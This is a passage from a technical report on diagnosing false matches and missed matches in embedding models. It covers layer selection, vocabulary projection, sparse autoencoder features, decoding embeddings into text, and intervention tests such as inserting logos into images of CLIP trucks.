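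About six evenly spaced layers and the last three are usually enough for a first comparison. For an embedding taken from a language model without further training, the second-to-last layer is a good candidate. *ReverseEOL* (2026) found this layer best or nearly best for sentence similarity in most of the models it tested, and the last layer consistently worse. Models trained to produce embeddings vary more. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) kept the final embedding and added token vectors from one chosen layer. The choice of layer changed the results by less than 0.8 points in one model, but in another the final layer was more than 2.5 points better than any other.

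Comparing a false match's score at each layer with the scores of random pairs at the same layer shows where the match arises. For example, two scanned tables with the same border might score higher than 60% of random pairs at layer 10, 70% at layer 17 and 99.9% at layer 24. The match becomes unusual between layers 17 and 24, so those are the layers at which to compare attributions. A pair that already stands out in the first few layers probably shares a surface feature, such as words or colours.

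Lists of nearest neighbours can extend this to the whole collection. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) measures how many neighbours an item keeps from one layer to the next by dividing the number of items that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. If two lists of ten have six items in common, the result is 6/14, or 0.43. The measure was designed for choosing between models, but a sudden drop also marks a layer worth examining. The drop doesn't show whether the new neighbours are better than the old ones.

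Replacing the final embedding with an earlier layer requires stronger evidence. A few hundred triplets, class labels or records of origin are enough if one half is used to choose the layer and the other half to test it. With 200 triplets, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The best of 30 layers will therefore look better than it is, and small differences between layers are weak evidence that one is better than another.

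If none of these are available, geometry offers some guidance. Batra and colleagues' Stable Geometry Index scores each layer using only unlabelled embeddings. One of its ingredients is the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the embeddings really use:

$$e = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i\Big)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total spread, measured by singular values. If $k$ directions have equal shares and the rest have none, $e$ equals $k$. The index is also higher for layers whose spread doesn't follow a simple power law, layers without extremely weak directions, and layers about 80% of the way through the network.

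Across 383 combinations of encoder, dataset and method of forming the embedding, choosing a layer with the index improved results by 1.20 percentage points over always using the final layer. Always choosing the best layer would have gained 3.00 points, so the index achieved 40% of the possible improvement. On sentence similarity, across all types of model, it gained 1.69 points, only about 15% of the possible improvement, and remained 9.41 points below the best layer. For diagnosing similarity, the index is therefore better for shortlisting layers than for making the final choice. It also measures general usefulness, so a layer that matches pictures by their logos could still score well.

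An earlier layer may remove one fault and introduce another, so it is worth comparing the old and new nearest neighbours for a random sample of items before switching. Switching also means embedding the whole collection again, although each embedding takes less computation when the model stops at an early layer. Some faults will remain in any layer. Rizwan and colleagues found errors caused by shared wording in every layer of the general-purpose language models they tested.

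## Translating an embedding into words or sparse features

Feature-pair attribution helps explain why two inputs match, but it reveals little about what an embedding has lost. If a passage's vector contains no trace of the name "Michael", no feature pair will show that the name is missing. Decoding translates a single vector into something readable, such as a ranked list of words, a few named features or a sentence. Comparing the translation with the original input can suggest what the vector lacks.

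### Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary

Many text encoders started out as language models. BERT, for example, learned to fill in masked words, and its last component, the language modelling head, turns a token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers who build an encoder from BERT normally set this head aside. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, reattached it to finished encoders and fed it the embeddings of whole texts. This technique is called vocabulary projection. For an embedding $h$, the probability of token $i$ is

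$$P(i) = \frac{\exp\big(v_i \cdot g(h)\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(v_j \cdot g(h)\big)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector that the language model stores for token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $g$ is a small function inside the original head. Unlike the token-identity probes in the previous section, this method requires no training. It could easily have produced nonsense, because contrastive training changes the encoder but not the head, and the head had only received vectors of single tokens.

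The results were easy to interpret. Ram and colleagues mainly studied DPR, a search model that uses one BERT-based encoder for questions and another for passages. For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the highest-ranked tokens included "justices" and "nine". Neither word is in the question, but "justices" is likely to appear in a relevant passage and "nine" is the answer.

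To measure this more broadly, they took questions from a standard collection, each paired with a passage that answers it, and listed the tokens that the question and passage shared. They left out punctuation and very common words. The table shows how many of the shared tokens ranked near the top of each projection.

| Projected vector | Top 20, BERT before retrieval training | Top 20, DPR | Top 100, DPR |
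|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16% | 63% | 78% |
| Passage | 8% | 53% | 69% |

Retrieval training therefore made the shared words much more prominent, even though it never used the head. It also made the passage encoder selective. In DPR's passage projections, the average reciprocal rank (one divided by the token's position in the list) was 26.1% for tokens shared with the question but only 3.0% for the passage's tokens in general. The encoder had apparently learned which words in a passage people are likely to ask about. A word that the encoder wrongly treats as unimportant may appear far down the list.

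### Token amnesia

Ram and colleagues give the example question "Where was Michael Jack born?" A passage in the collection states that Michael Jack was born in Folkestone, England, and its title includes "Michael". But "michael" ranked low in the passage's projection, and DPR failed to retrieve the passage. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia. In this report's terms, it can cause a false separation.

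To test whether this happens more generally, they selected questions for which BM25, a search method that matches words, ranked a correct passage in its top five results. These questions and passages share informative words, so a good encoder should be able to match them too. For each pair, they recorded the worst rank of any shared token in the passage's projection. This rank was typically much better when DPR also placed the passage in its top five than when it didn't. The question projections showed the same trend.

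This is a correlation, and an unusual name could cause both problems. An encoder may represent a rare person poorly in several ways, and the missing token is only the most visible one.

Ram and colleagues then tried to put the missing words back. For every token $t$ in the vocabulary, they searched for a vector $s_t$ that makes the head predict that token almost with certainty. They rescaled these vectors so that no direction dominated. For a text with $n$ tokens, they took a weighted average $a$ of the tokens' vectors, scaled it to length 1 and added it to the text's embedding $e$:

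$$e' = e + \lambda\,\frac{a}{\|a\|}, \qquad a = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n}{n}$$

Here $s_1$ is the vector for the text's first token and $w_1$ is its weight, which is larger for rarer tokens. The constant $\lambda$ controls how much the added words count. The repair works on both questions and passages and doesn't require retraining the encoder. The researchers tested it on BEIR, a varied set of retrieval benchmarks, and on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named people, places and things. The table gives a measure of ranking quality for BEIR and the percentage of questions with a correct passage in the top 20 for EntityQuestions.

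| Encoder | BEIR before | BEIR after | EntityQuestions before | EntityQuestions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 21.4 | 26.4 | 49.7 | 65.4 |
| S-MPNet | 43.1 | 44.1 | 57.6 | 68.5 |
| Spider | 27.4 | 29.5 | 66.3 | 68.9 |

The gains on EntityQuestions are large, as expected if the encoders have token amnesia. But the repair adds every word of a text, including those that already ranked high, so the gains show that the encoders benefit from more information about wording but don't show that forgotten words caused their failures. A more direct test would compare adding only the low-ranked words with adding only the high-ranked ones. BM25 still did better than all three repaired encoders on EntityQuestions, with 71.4%.

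The repair could also make some false matches worse. Two instructions that differ only in "withhold" and "administer" share nearly all their words, so adding the words to both embeddings would probably bring the embeddings even closer together.

### Vocabulary projection in newer models

Ram and colleagues studied three encoders with 110 million parameters each, but most leading text encoders are now much larger and come from language models that predict the next word. In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) tested projection on eight such encoders, built from language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts and multiplied each embedding by the underlying language model's table of output tokens.

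In all eight, the ten highest-scoring tokens usually included at least one from the text, and others were related to it. A question about the diseases of parrots produced "disease", "birds" and "suscept". Search using only these tokens reached about 80% of the original embeddings' performance. Vocabulary projection therefore still works for embedding models based on large language models, at least for finding a text's main topics.

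The projection is less reliable for finding gaps. Nie and colleagues also measured how completely it covered a text. For a text with 30 different tokens, they calculated what share of the 30 highest-scoring tokens came from the text. This share was low for all the embedding models, so a word can be missing from the top of the list even though the embedding contains it. A simple check is to replace "Michael" with "Peter" in the passage and project the new embedding. If the score of "michael" drops sharply, the original embedding contained the name.

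In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) projected embeddings from versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral that had not been trained for embedding. The top words were mostly frequent and uninformative. Nie and colleagues had also found "and" and "the" at the top in their untuned models. Wu and colleagues link this to the narrow cone that embeddings occupy. They suggest that the cone's centre corresponds to an average of tokens, weighted by how often each occurs in text.

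They estimated this average token from word frequencies and found that it depends mainly on the directions with the largest and smallest singular values in the output table. A direction's singular value measures how strongly it affects the token scores. Removing these directions from the embeddings improved results on MTEB by up to 14.1% without any training. Common words at the top of a projection may therefore reflect what all the model's embeddings share and reveal little about the text.

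For diagnosis, it helps to subtract each token's average score across a few thousand of the collection's texts. Suppose "the" scores 9.0 for one text and 8.9 on average, while "retinoid" scores 6.0 for that text and 1.0 on average. The raw scores rank "the" first, but after the subtraction "retinoid" scores 5.0 and "the" scores 0.1.

Projection isn't possible if the provider publishes neither the encoder nor the language model behind it. It also fails if the developers added a final layer that moves the embeddings into a space the language model's original head doesn't fit. Sparse autoencoders avoid both problems because they need only the embeddings.

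### Splitting an embedding into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few features chosen from a long list. An embedding $h$ might have about a thousand dimensions and the list many thousands of features, of which only 32 or 64 are active for a given text. In the version that Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained, the encoder computes the feature activations $z$ and the decoder rebuilds the embedding from them:

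$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i} z_i\, d_i$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the strongest activations, about $k$ per text, and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has a direction $d_i$ in the embedding space. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

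where the second term discourages features that never become active. No similarity labels are involved.

The features have no names at first, so Park and colleagues collected the passages that activated each feature most strongly and had a language model summarise what they had in common. One passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s activated features that the model described as historical financial benchmarks of 1960, income-related contexts, and cultural and fashion changes in the 1960s and 70s. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes another way to name a feature, which is to project its direction $d_i$ onto the vocabulary. If the top tokens all concern food, the feature is probably about food.

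Park and colleagues trained their autoencoders on embeddings that SimLM, a search model, produced for about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. They then searched with the rebuilt embeddings. They measured search quality by the average reciprocal rank of the first correct passage, counting only the top ten results. SimLM's original embeddings scored 0.411.

| Active features per text ($k$) | Reconstruction error | Search quality | Odd passage identified |
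|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 0.164 | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 76.4% |

The reconstruction error is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average embedding. The last column measures how coherent the features are. A language model was given nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and had to pick out the odd one. Increasing the number of active features improved the reconstruction but made each feature harder to interpret.

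Even an error of 0.107 can matter when two texts differ only slightly. The "withhold" and "administer" instructions had a cosine of 0.9608, which is a squared distance of 0.078 for embeddings of length 1. An autoencoder with a typical squared error near 0.1 could lose the whole difference between them. Before using features to explain a pair, it is therefore worth comparing the similarity of the rebuilt embeddings with the original score.

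Park and colleagues also tested whether the features helped people predict the search model's behaviour. People were shown the feature descriptions and activations for a query and two passages, and were asked which passage the model had ranked higher. The most informative cases paired an irrelevant passage in the model's top 1,000 with a relevant one outside it, so choosing the relevant passage was always wrong. People answered correctly in 92.1% of these cases. The features therefore helped them recognise the model's mistakes, although predicting the order of two passages inside the top ten would be harder.

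### Dividing a similarity score among features

If two texts have activations $z$ and $z'$, the dot product of their rebuilt embeddings, leaving out the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} z_i\, z'_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

If all the directions had length 1 and stood at right angles to each other, only features active in both texts would contribute, and the score would reduce to

$$\sum_{i} z_i\, z'_i$$

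This shorter sum is much easier to read, but it doesn't exactly equal the original model's score. A 1,000-dimensional space has at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the thousands of features must overlap. Suppose the directions for "laboratory" and "blood test" have a dot product of 0.5. If "laboratory" has an activation of 1 in one text and "blood test" has an activation of 1 in the other, the pair adds 0.5 to the longer sum and nothing to the shorter one.

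The shorter sum is exact for a search system that compares the activations themselves. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, built such a system for medical questions. They trained autoencoders on the embeddings of BGE, MedEmbed and Google's Gemini model, using questions and passages from CURE, a collection of 244,600 medical texts. Their loss combines the average squared reconstruction errors for documents and queries with the contrastive InfoNCE loss, applied to the activations:

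$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}$$

The contrastive part uses experts' labels of which passages answer which questions. With these labels, ranking quality on CURE rose from 53.06 out of 100 for BGE's own embeddings to 57.07 for its sparse features with 64 active, and 60.50 with 256. The gain helps search but is a problem for diagnosis, because features that rank passages better than BGE does can't describe it faithfully.

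Someone without labels would have to set $\lambda$ to zero. The table shows how the ranking quality then changed compared with the original embeddings.

| Active features | BGE on CURE | Gemini on CURE | BGE on five other collections | Gemini on five other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | −5.2 | −7.0 | −2.9 to −7.9 | −8.7 to −13.2 |
| 128 | −1.7 | −5.1 | −1.0 to −4.5 | −5.6 to −9.3 |
| 256 | +0.1 | −3.1 | −2.5 to +1.6 | −3.8 to −6.1 |

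Features trained only for reconstruction can therefore preserve nearly all of BGE's performance, but it takes many of them, and Gemini's larger embeddings need more than BGE's do.

Bouchacourt and Brison used the label-trained version with 64 active BGE features to explain a failed search. The question was which laboratory monitoring newborns need when taking oral retinoids, and how often. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth, although it doesn't mention children. The correct passage, which recommends blood lipid and liver tests every three months, came 23rd. The table shows the four features that separated the two passages most. Each feature's contribution is its activation for the question multiplied by its activation for the passage.

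| Feature | Activation in the question | Activation in the acne passage | Contribution | Activation in the correct passage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.183 | 0.306 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |
| Retinoids | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.150 | 0.248 | 0.099 |
| Surveillance | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Infant health | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.044 |

The acne passage ranked above the correct passage because it states the general topic explicitly. The correct passage names the tests but doesn't use the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and the features for those words were both inactive. Infant health, the part of the question that ruled out the acne passage, counted for too little to make up the difference.

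The four features account for 53% of the acne passage's score and 35% of the correct passage's, so the total scores are about 0.48 and 0.41. The acne passage leads by 0.11 on these four features but only about 0.08 overall, so the remaining features slightly favoured the correct passage. Showing only the features that differ most hides this offsetting effect and makes the explanation look cleaner than it is.

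It also explains the ranking by sparse features rather than the ranking by BGE. In BGE's own space, "laboratory" in the question might partly match "liver function tests" in the passage, an overlap that the shorter sum leaves out. Attributing the error to BGE would first require checking that its original embeddings also place the acne passage closer to the question.

### Features that vanish

An inactive feature doesn't prove that the text lacks the concept. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show why with a small example. Suppose that a two-dimensional embedding has to store three concepts. The first has its own axis, while the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. A text in which the concepts have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 then gets the embedding

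$$h = (0.5,\; 1.0 - 0.8) = (0.5,\; 0.2)$$

An autoencoder with the right directions would return strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest concept looks weaker than the first, and the third disappears. Cui and colleagues prove that the standard training objective can have such solutions, and that an autoencoder recovers all the original concepts only if they are so rare that two almost never occur together. Their proof assumes a regular arrangement of the concepts and a simplified autoencoder without constants.

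In this example, the autoencoder describes the embedding correctly, because the two opposing concepts cancel and any similarity score would reflect only the remaining 0.2. It would be a mistake to conclude that the text didn't mention the third concept, or that the encoder never detected it.

Features can also vanish because of the cutoff at $k$. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often features of GPT-2's internal activations that were active for a text stayed active for a paraphrase. For rare features, the average share that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Common features were much more stable.

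The cause was crowding near the cutoff, where tiny changes determine which features are listed. For one autoencoder, 94.1% of the features closest to the cutoff dropped out in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Some dropouts may be legitimate, because a feature can represent a specific word that the paraphrase replaced.

The cutoff matters especially for false separations. If "infant health" is active in one text and inactive in its paraphrase, the encoder may have treated the texts differently, or the feature may have ranked 64th in the first and 65th in the second, just below the cutoff. Looking at the activations before the cutoff is applied distinguishes the two cases.

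### Comparing trained features with random ones

The features also may not correspond to anything the encoder uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

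Park and colleagues' autoencoders explained 81 to 89% of the variance (one minus the reconstruction error in their table), but that alone doesn't guarantee that the autoencoders found the right features. Park and colleagues used BatchTopK, one of the three types that did badly in this test, while Bouchacourt and Brison used TopK.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on activations from real language models and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed random. In one version, for instance, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The random versions did almost as well on the usual measures:

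| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features identify known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well features allow targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results come from a language model's internal activations, but embeddings may well have the same problem. Contrastive training places similar texts close together, so the texts furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble each other. A language model could then easily write a sensible description for a random direction, and picking the odd passage out of ten would also be easier than it seems.

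A description that makes sense is therefore weak evidence for a feature. Park and colleagues' test with human predictions is stronger because it concerns the search model's actual rankings, but partly random features might do well on that test too. Anyone who trains an autoencoder for diagnosis should also train a partly random one on the same embeddings and run the same tests on both. Training two or three autoencoders from different random starts also helps. If a "logo" feature accounts for a false match in only one of them, the explanation probably reflects the autoencoder more than the embedding model.

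### Descriptions that miss the surface pattern

Even a genuine feature can be mislabelled. In Bouchacourt and Brison's study, a question about the impact of kidney stones on quality of life activated a feature that a language model had labelled "pandemic impact". The feature probably responds more generally to a disease's effects on people's lives. The label may have come from examples that concerned a pandemic.

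They tested their descriptions by having a language model use each one to predict whether the feature would be active in a new text. The predictions correlated with the truth at 0.44 on CURE and at 0.23 to 0.33 on the other collections. Five medical experts did much better, together classifying 27 of 30 passages correctly, but their 30 features came from the 60 with the best interpretability scores.

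In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how such descriptions go wrong. Using the team's software, three experts each gave a final category to about a hundred of 16,384 features from the language model Gemma 2, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The descriptions were adequate for 45 to 51% of the features. Another 43 to 46% responded to examples with no coherent pattern. In the remaining cases, the descriptions usually missed either a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word, or the context, such as the topic or tone.

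These percentages are rough. The classifier's labels often disagreed with a reference set that one of the researchers built with a language model's help. The experts' counts of descriptions that missed a surface pattern ranged from 70 to 1,187, but their counts of incoherent features were much closer. Automatic scores were a poor substitute for the experts' judgement. Labelling by score alone identified only 10% of the incoherent features in the reference set and marked 58% of them as well explained.

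For someone looking for false matches, the most harmful error is a description that misses a surface pattern. If a feature responds to a standard disclaimer at the bottom of a company's contracts, but a language model describes it as "commercial law", a false match between two contracts would look like a match in subject matter. Kim and colleagues found a milder case in which one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. An expert noticed the problem only when reading examples for both features side by side.

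It is therefore safer to read the texts that activate a feature before reading its description. One of the experts read the descriptions first and later had to reverse three judgements. The texts should include some that activate the feature only weakly, because the strongest examples can all share a topic by chance.

### Turning an embedding back into text

A third approach is to use a language model to write out the text behind an embedding. *SemCSE-Multi* (2025) does this for embeddings that each represent one aspect of a scientific paper. A small network converts the embedding into five vectors, which a language model receives in place of ordinary input tokens. Training adjusts only the small network, so that the language model reproduces the sentence the embedding came from. Readers can then get a written description of a point on a map of research papers.

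The method needs only pairs of texts and embeddings, so it also works with a closed model. Its main weakness is that the decoder is a language model, which writes fluently even when the embedding lacks the necessary information. If a passage's embedding has lost the name "Michael", the decoder may supply another common name in an equally convincing sentence. A poor reconstruction also doesn't show that the embedding is poor.

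*LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) demonstrates this second point. It trains an embedding model to represent the answer a language model would give to a query. For example, a question about polar bears produces an embedding that projects onto "Arctic", "ice" and "snow". When training included a reconstruction loss, a language model could turn over 81% of the embeddings into valid continuations of the query, as judged by another language model. Without that loss, the embeddings were still of high quality, but almost none could be turned into valid continuations.

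A decoder therefore needs a test on known differences before anyone relies on it to find unknown ones. One could embed a few hundred sentence pairs that differ in a single word, such as "inside" and "outside", and count how often the decoder restores the right word. None of these sentences should appear in the decoder's training data. Both words in a pair should also be equally plausible in context, or the decoder could restore the right word without using the embedding.

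If the decoder reliably restores "inside" and "outside", the embeddings contain the difference even when their cosine is close to 1, and the fault is in how the cosine weighs it. If the decoder does no better than guessing, the embeddings may have lost the difference, or the decoder may be too weak to extract it. Training a larger decoder, or training the same one on more pairs of this kind, helps distinguish these two explanations.

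## Testing a suspected fault and repairing it

Attributions can suggest what a model relies on. Confirming this requires changing the suspected feature and checking whether the result changes as predicted. Kauffmann and colleagues, who traced CLIP's match between two garbage trucks to a logo, tested several suspected faults this way and repaired some of them. Their study, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The figures below are from its preprint.

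### Writing on chest X-rays

PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions, matched COVID-positive chest X-rays by the writing on them. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* describes this reliance on text as inherited from CLIP.

To test whether the fault mattered in practice, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to detect COVID-19. They imitated the early pandemic, when positive scans were scarce. All their positive scans came from a GitHub collection that pooled images from many sources. Most of the negative scans came from NIH, an older archive of images from a single hospital.

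The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative scans, was 88.6% on the whole test set but 75.2% on the GitHub scans. It labelled 40% of the GitHub negatives as positive, compared with none of the NIH negatives. The test set had only 25 GitHub negatives, so the 40% represents about ten images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 23% to 59%. The exact false positive rate on GitHub scans is therefore uncertain, although it is clearly higher than on NIH scans.

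Text on the scans could explain these errors, but so could several other features. In the training data, 62% of the GitHub scans were positive and none of the NIH scans were, so any sign that a scan came from GitHub, such as its contrast or cropping, would push the classifier towards a positive answer. The classifier's attributions did highlight the writing, and evidence for a negative answer often came from marks in the upper right corner, but nobody tested the effect of changing the writing. A direct test would be to paint over the writing on the GitHub negatives and count how many false positives disappear, then repeat this with an equal area elsewhere on each scan as a control.

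Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) have since run an insertion test on another medical model, a version of CLIP trained for dermatology. In *Dyslexify*, they added misleading labels to photographs of skin lesions, and the model's accuracy at recognising melanoma fell from 84.1% to 62.1% on one collection. This shows that text can override medical content in such a model. However, a wrong diagnosis written across a picture is a stronger influence than a hospital's routine marks, so the result doesn't settle the X-ray case.

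### Adding a logo to every truck

In the more direct test with trucks, Kauffmann and colleagues inserted the logo into all 400 test pictures. The accuracy of the truck classifier built on CLIP's embeddings fell by 4.5 percentage points, so it classified 18 fewer pictures correctly.

The kind of error is better evidence than the number of errors. If the classifier uses the logo as a sign of a garbage truck, it should mistake other trucks for garbage trucks. It did so in 43 of its 78 errors (55.1%), compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

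Those encoders also serve as a control. The same logo lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points for SimCLR, Barlow Twins and an encoder trained with class labels, so covering part of the picture didn't make the trucks much harder to recognise. A blank patch of the same size would have been a useful second control, because it could have shown whether CLIP was reacting to the writing or to any unfamiliar object in the corner.

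The test used a classifier, but the embeddings also showed the effect. In a plot of the original and altered pictures, CLIP's embeddings formed separate clusters with and without the logo, while the other encoders' embeddings did not. For a search engine, one could measure the effect on the similarity score by adding the logo to both pictures in unrelated pairs. Suppose this raises the average cosine from 0.55 to 0.70, while adding a blank patch to both raises it to 0.58. The logo then raises the average by 0.12 more than the blank patch does.

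The version of CLIP in this test is a convolutional network, in which each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. To repair the fault, Kauffmann and colleagues took an early layer, removed the maps that responded most strongly to text, and built the classifier on the resulting embeddings.

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with the logo |
|---|---|---|
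| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five or ten maps almost eliminated the logo's effect without measurably reducing accuracy on the original pictures. Removing 20 also made the logo irrelevant, but reduced that accuracy by almost four points. The gap between the two columns is therefore a poor guide to how many maps to remove, since an encoder that ignored its input would have no gap.

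The study didn't compare this with removing randomly chosen maps, which would show whether the choice of maps mattered. It also measured the repair only on trucks. The repair may have made CLIP worse at matching pictures of shop signs or book covers, and a truck classifier would not show that.

### Selecting fish pictures that contain people

Attributions for pictures of fish highlighted the people holding them. CLIP relied on faces, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied more on bodies. Inserting a person into a photograph convincingly is hard, so Kauffmann and colleagues instead used an object detector to find the test pictures with people in them. They also reweighted the 16 kinds of fish, because anglers pose with some kinds much more often than others.

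| Encoder | All pictures | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with class labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points on pictures with people, while the encoder trained with class labels lost 2.0. This suggests that about 5.5 points were specific to Barlow Twins. Any encoder could have lost the other 2.0, for example because a fish in someone's hands is partly hidden.

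The last column weakens the case for SimCLR, whose accuracy was practically the same with and without people. For every encoder, accuracy was also lower on both subsets than on the full test set. If all pictures counted equally, the overall accuracy would have to lie between the accuracies on the two subsets, so part of each drop must come from the reweighting.

The errors do provide some support. On pictures with people, more than 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors were mistaken answers among the six kinds of fish that people most often pose with, compared with 55.4% for the encoder trained with class labels.

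Inserting a feature is a cleaner test than selecting a subset because each altered picture is otherwise identical to its original. Pictures with people differ from those without in many other ways, including the background, the lighting, the size of the fish and whether it is in the water. Reweighting the classes removes only one of these differences. An insertion can still fail if it looks so artificial that the encoder responds to the editing, but inserting something irrelevant as well can detect this. When insertion is impractical, painting over the person is usually better than comparing different photographs.

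### Attribution over frequencies

Some surface features, such as the grain of a photograph, cover the whole picture, so a heatmap over pixels can't separate them from the objects. Kauffmann and colleagues found this problem in a system that detects defective products by flagging any picture that is too dissimilar to every normal example.

The simplest system, D2Neighbors, compares pixels directly. For a new picture $x$ and normal pictures $u_j$, the anomaly score is a soft minimum of the squared distances $\|x-u_j\|^2$, so the nearest normal pictures count most. D2Neighbors' F1 score for finding defects was above 0.9 on five of 15 kinds of product (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood). F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Heatmaps showed that the anomaly score came mostly from the defects but partly from the background.

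To find out what in the background mattered, the researchers split the score by frequency. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across a picture, and high frequencies describe differences between neighbouring pixels. The discrete cosine transform, which is also the basis of JPEG compression, writes any picture as a sum of fixed patterns $v_k$, one for each frequency. These patterns have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, so the squared distance splits exactly:

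$$\|x-u_j\|^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k\cdot(x-u_j)\big)^2$$

Suppose a two-pixel picture differs from a normal picture by 3 in one pixel and 1 in the other. The squared distance is 10, of which the low-frequency pattern $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $(4/\sqrt{2})^2 = 8$ and the high-frequency pattern $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $(2/\sqrt{2})^2 = 2$.

The full method first divides the anomaly score among the normal pictures, giving picture $j$ a share $R_j$. It then divides each share among the frequencies in proportion to the squares above:

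$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{\big(v_k\cdot(x-u_j)\big)^2}{\|x-u_j\|^2}\,R_j$$

One can add two steps before a neural network's first layer, the first converting the picture to frequencies and the second converting it back. The first layer still receives the same input, so the model's output doesn't change, but LRP can stop between the two steps and assign relevance to frequencies.

In D2Neighbors, the true defects appeared mainly at middle frequencies, while much of the background's contribution to the anomaly score came from high frequencies, such as specks on pills and toothbrush bristles. This led to the prediction that cleaner pictures would make the system worse. If fine noise adds to every anomaly score, removing it will lower the scores of defective products too. For example, with an alarm threshold of 10, a defect that contributes 4 and noise that contributes 7 will together set off the alarm.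 If better image processing cuts the noise to 2, the same defect will go unnoticed.

Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by changing how the software shrinks the photographs. The old method kept single pixels and discarded their neighbours, while the new one averaged neighbouring pixels, which removed much of the fine noise. With the new method, the system missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

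Variants of D2Neighbors provide a further check. They replace the squared difference between pixels with the plain difference or its fourth power. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 1 and noise changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each. With plain differences, the noise contributes 10 and the defect 1. With squares, each contributes 1. With fourth powers, the noise contributes only 0.01. The variants that are more exposed to noise should therefore suffer more from the new resizing method, and they did:

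| System | Old resizing | New resizing | New resizing after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

PatchCore, which compares small regions of the picture using a trained network's intermediate representations, was affected too. Its score for toothbrushes fell from 0.89 to 0.64, so the problem isn't limited to comparing raw pixels.

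The repair was a layer that slightly blurs every picture before it enters the system, including both the stored normal examples and the new pictures being tested. It restored or improved the average F1 score of all four systems. A blur could hide hairline scratches, but results improved even for the toothbrushes, whose defects include thin bent bristles. But the researchers tested only the five products on which D2Neighbors already worked well, so a factory should repeat the test with its own smallest defects.

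### Switching off CLIP's response to text

Newer versions of CLIP are mostly transformers, in which several attention operations, called heads, run in parallel in each layer. A class token collects information from the image patches and becomes the final embedding. Hufe and colleagues looked for heads that carry written words into this token and switched them off.

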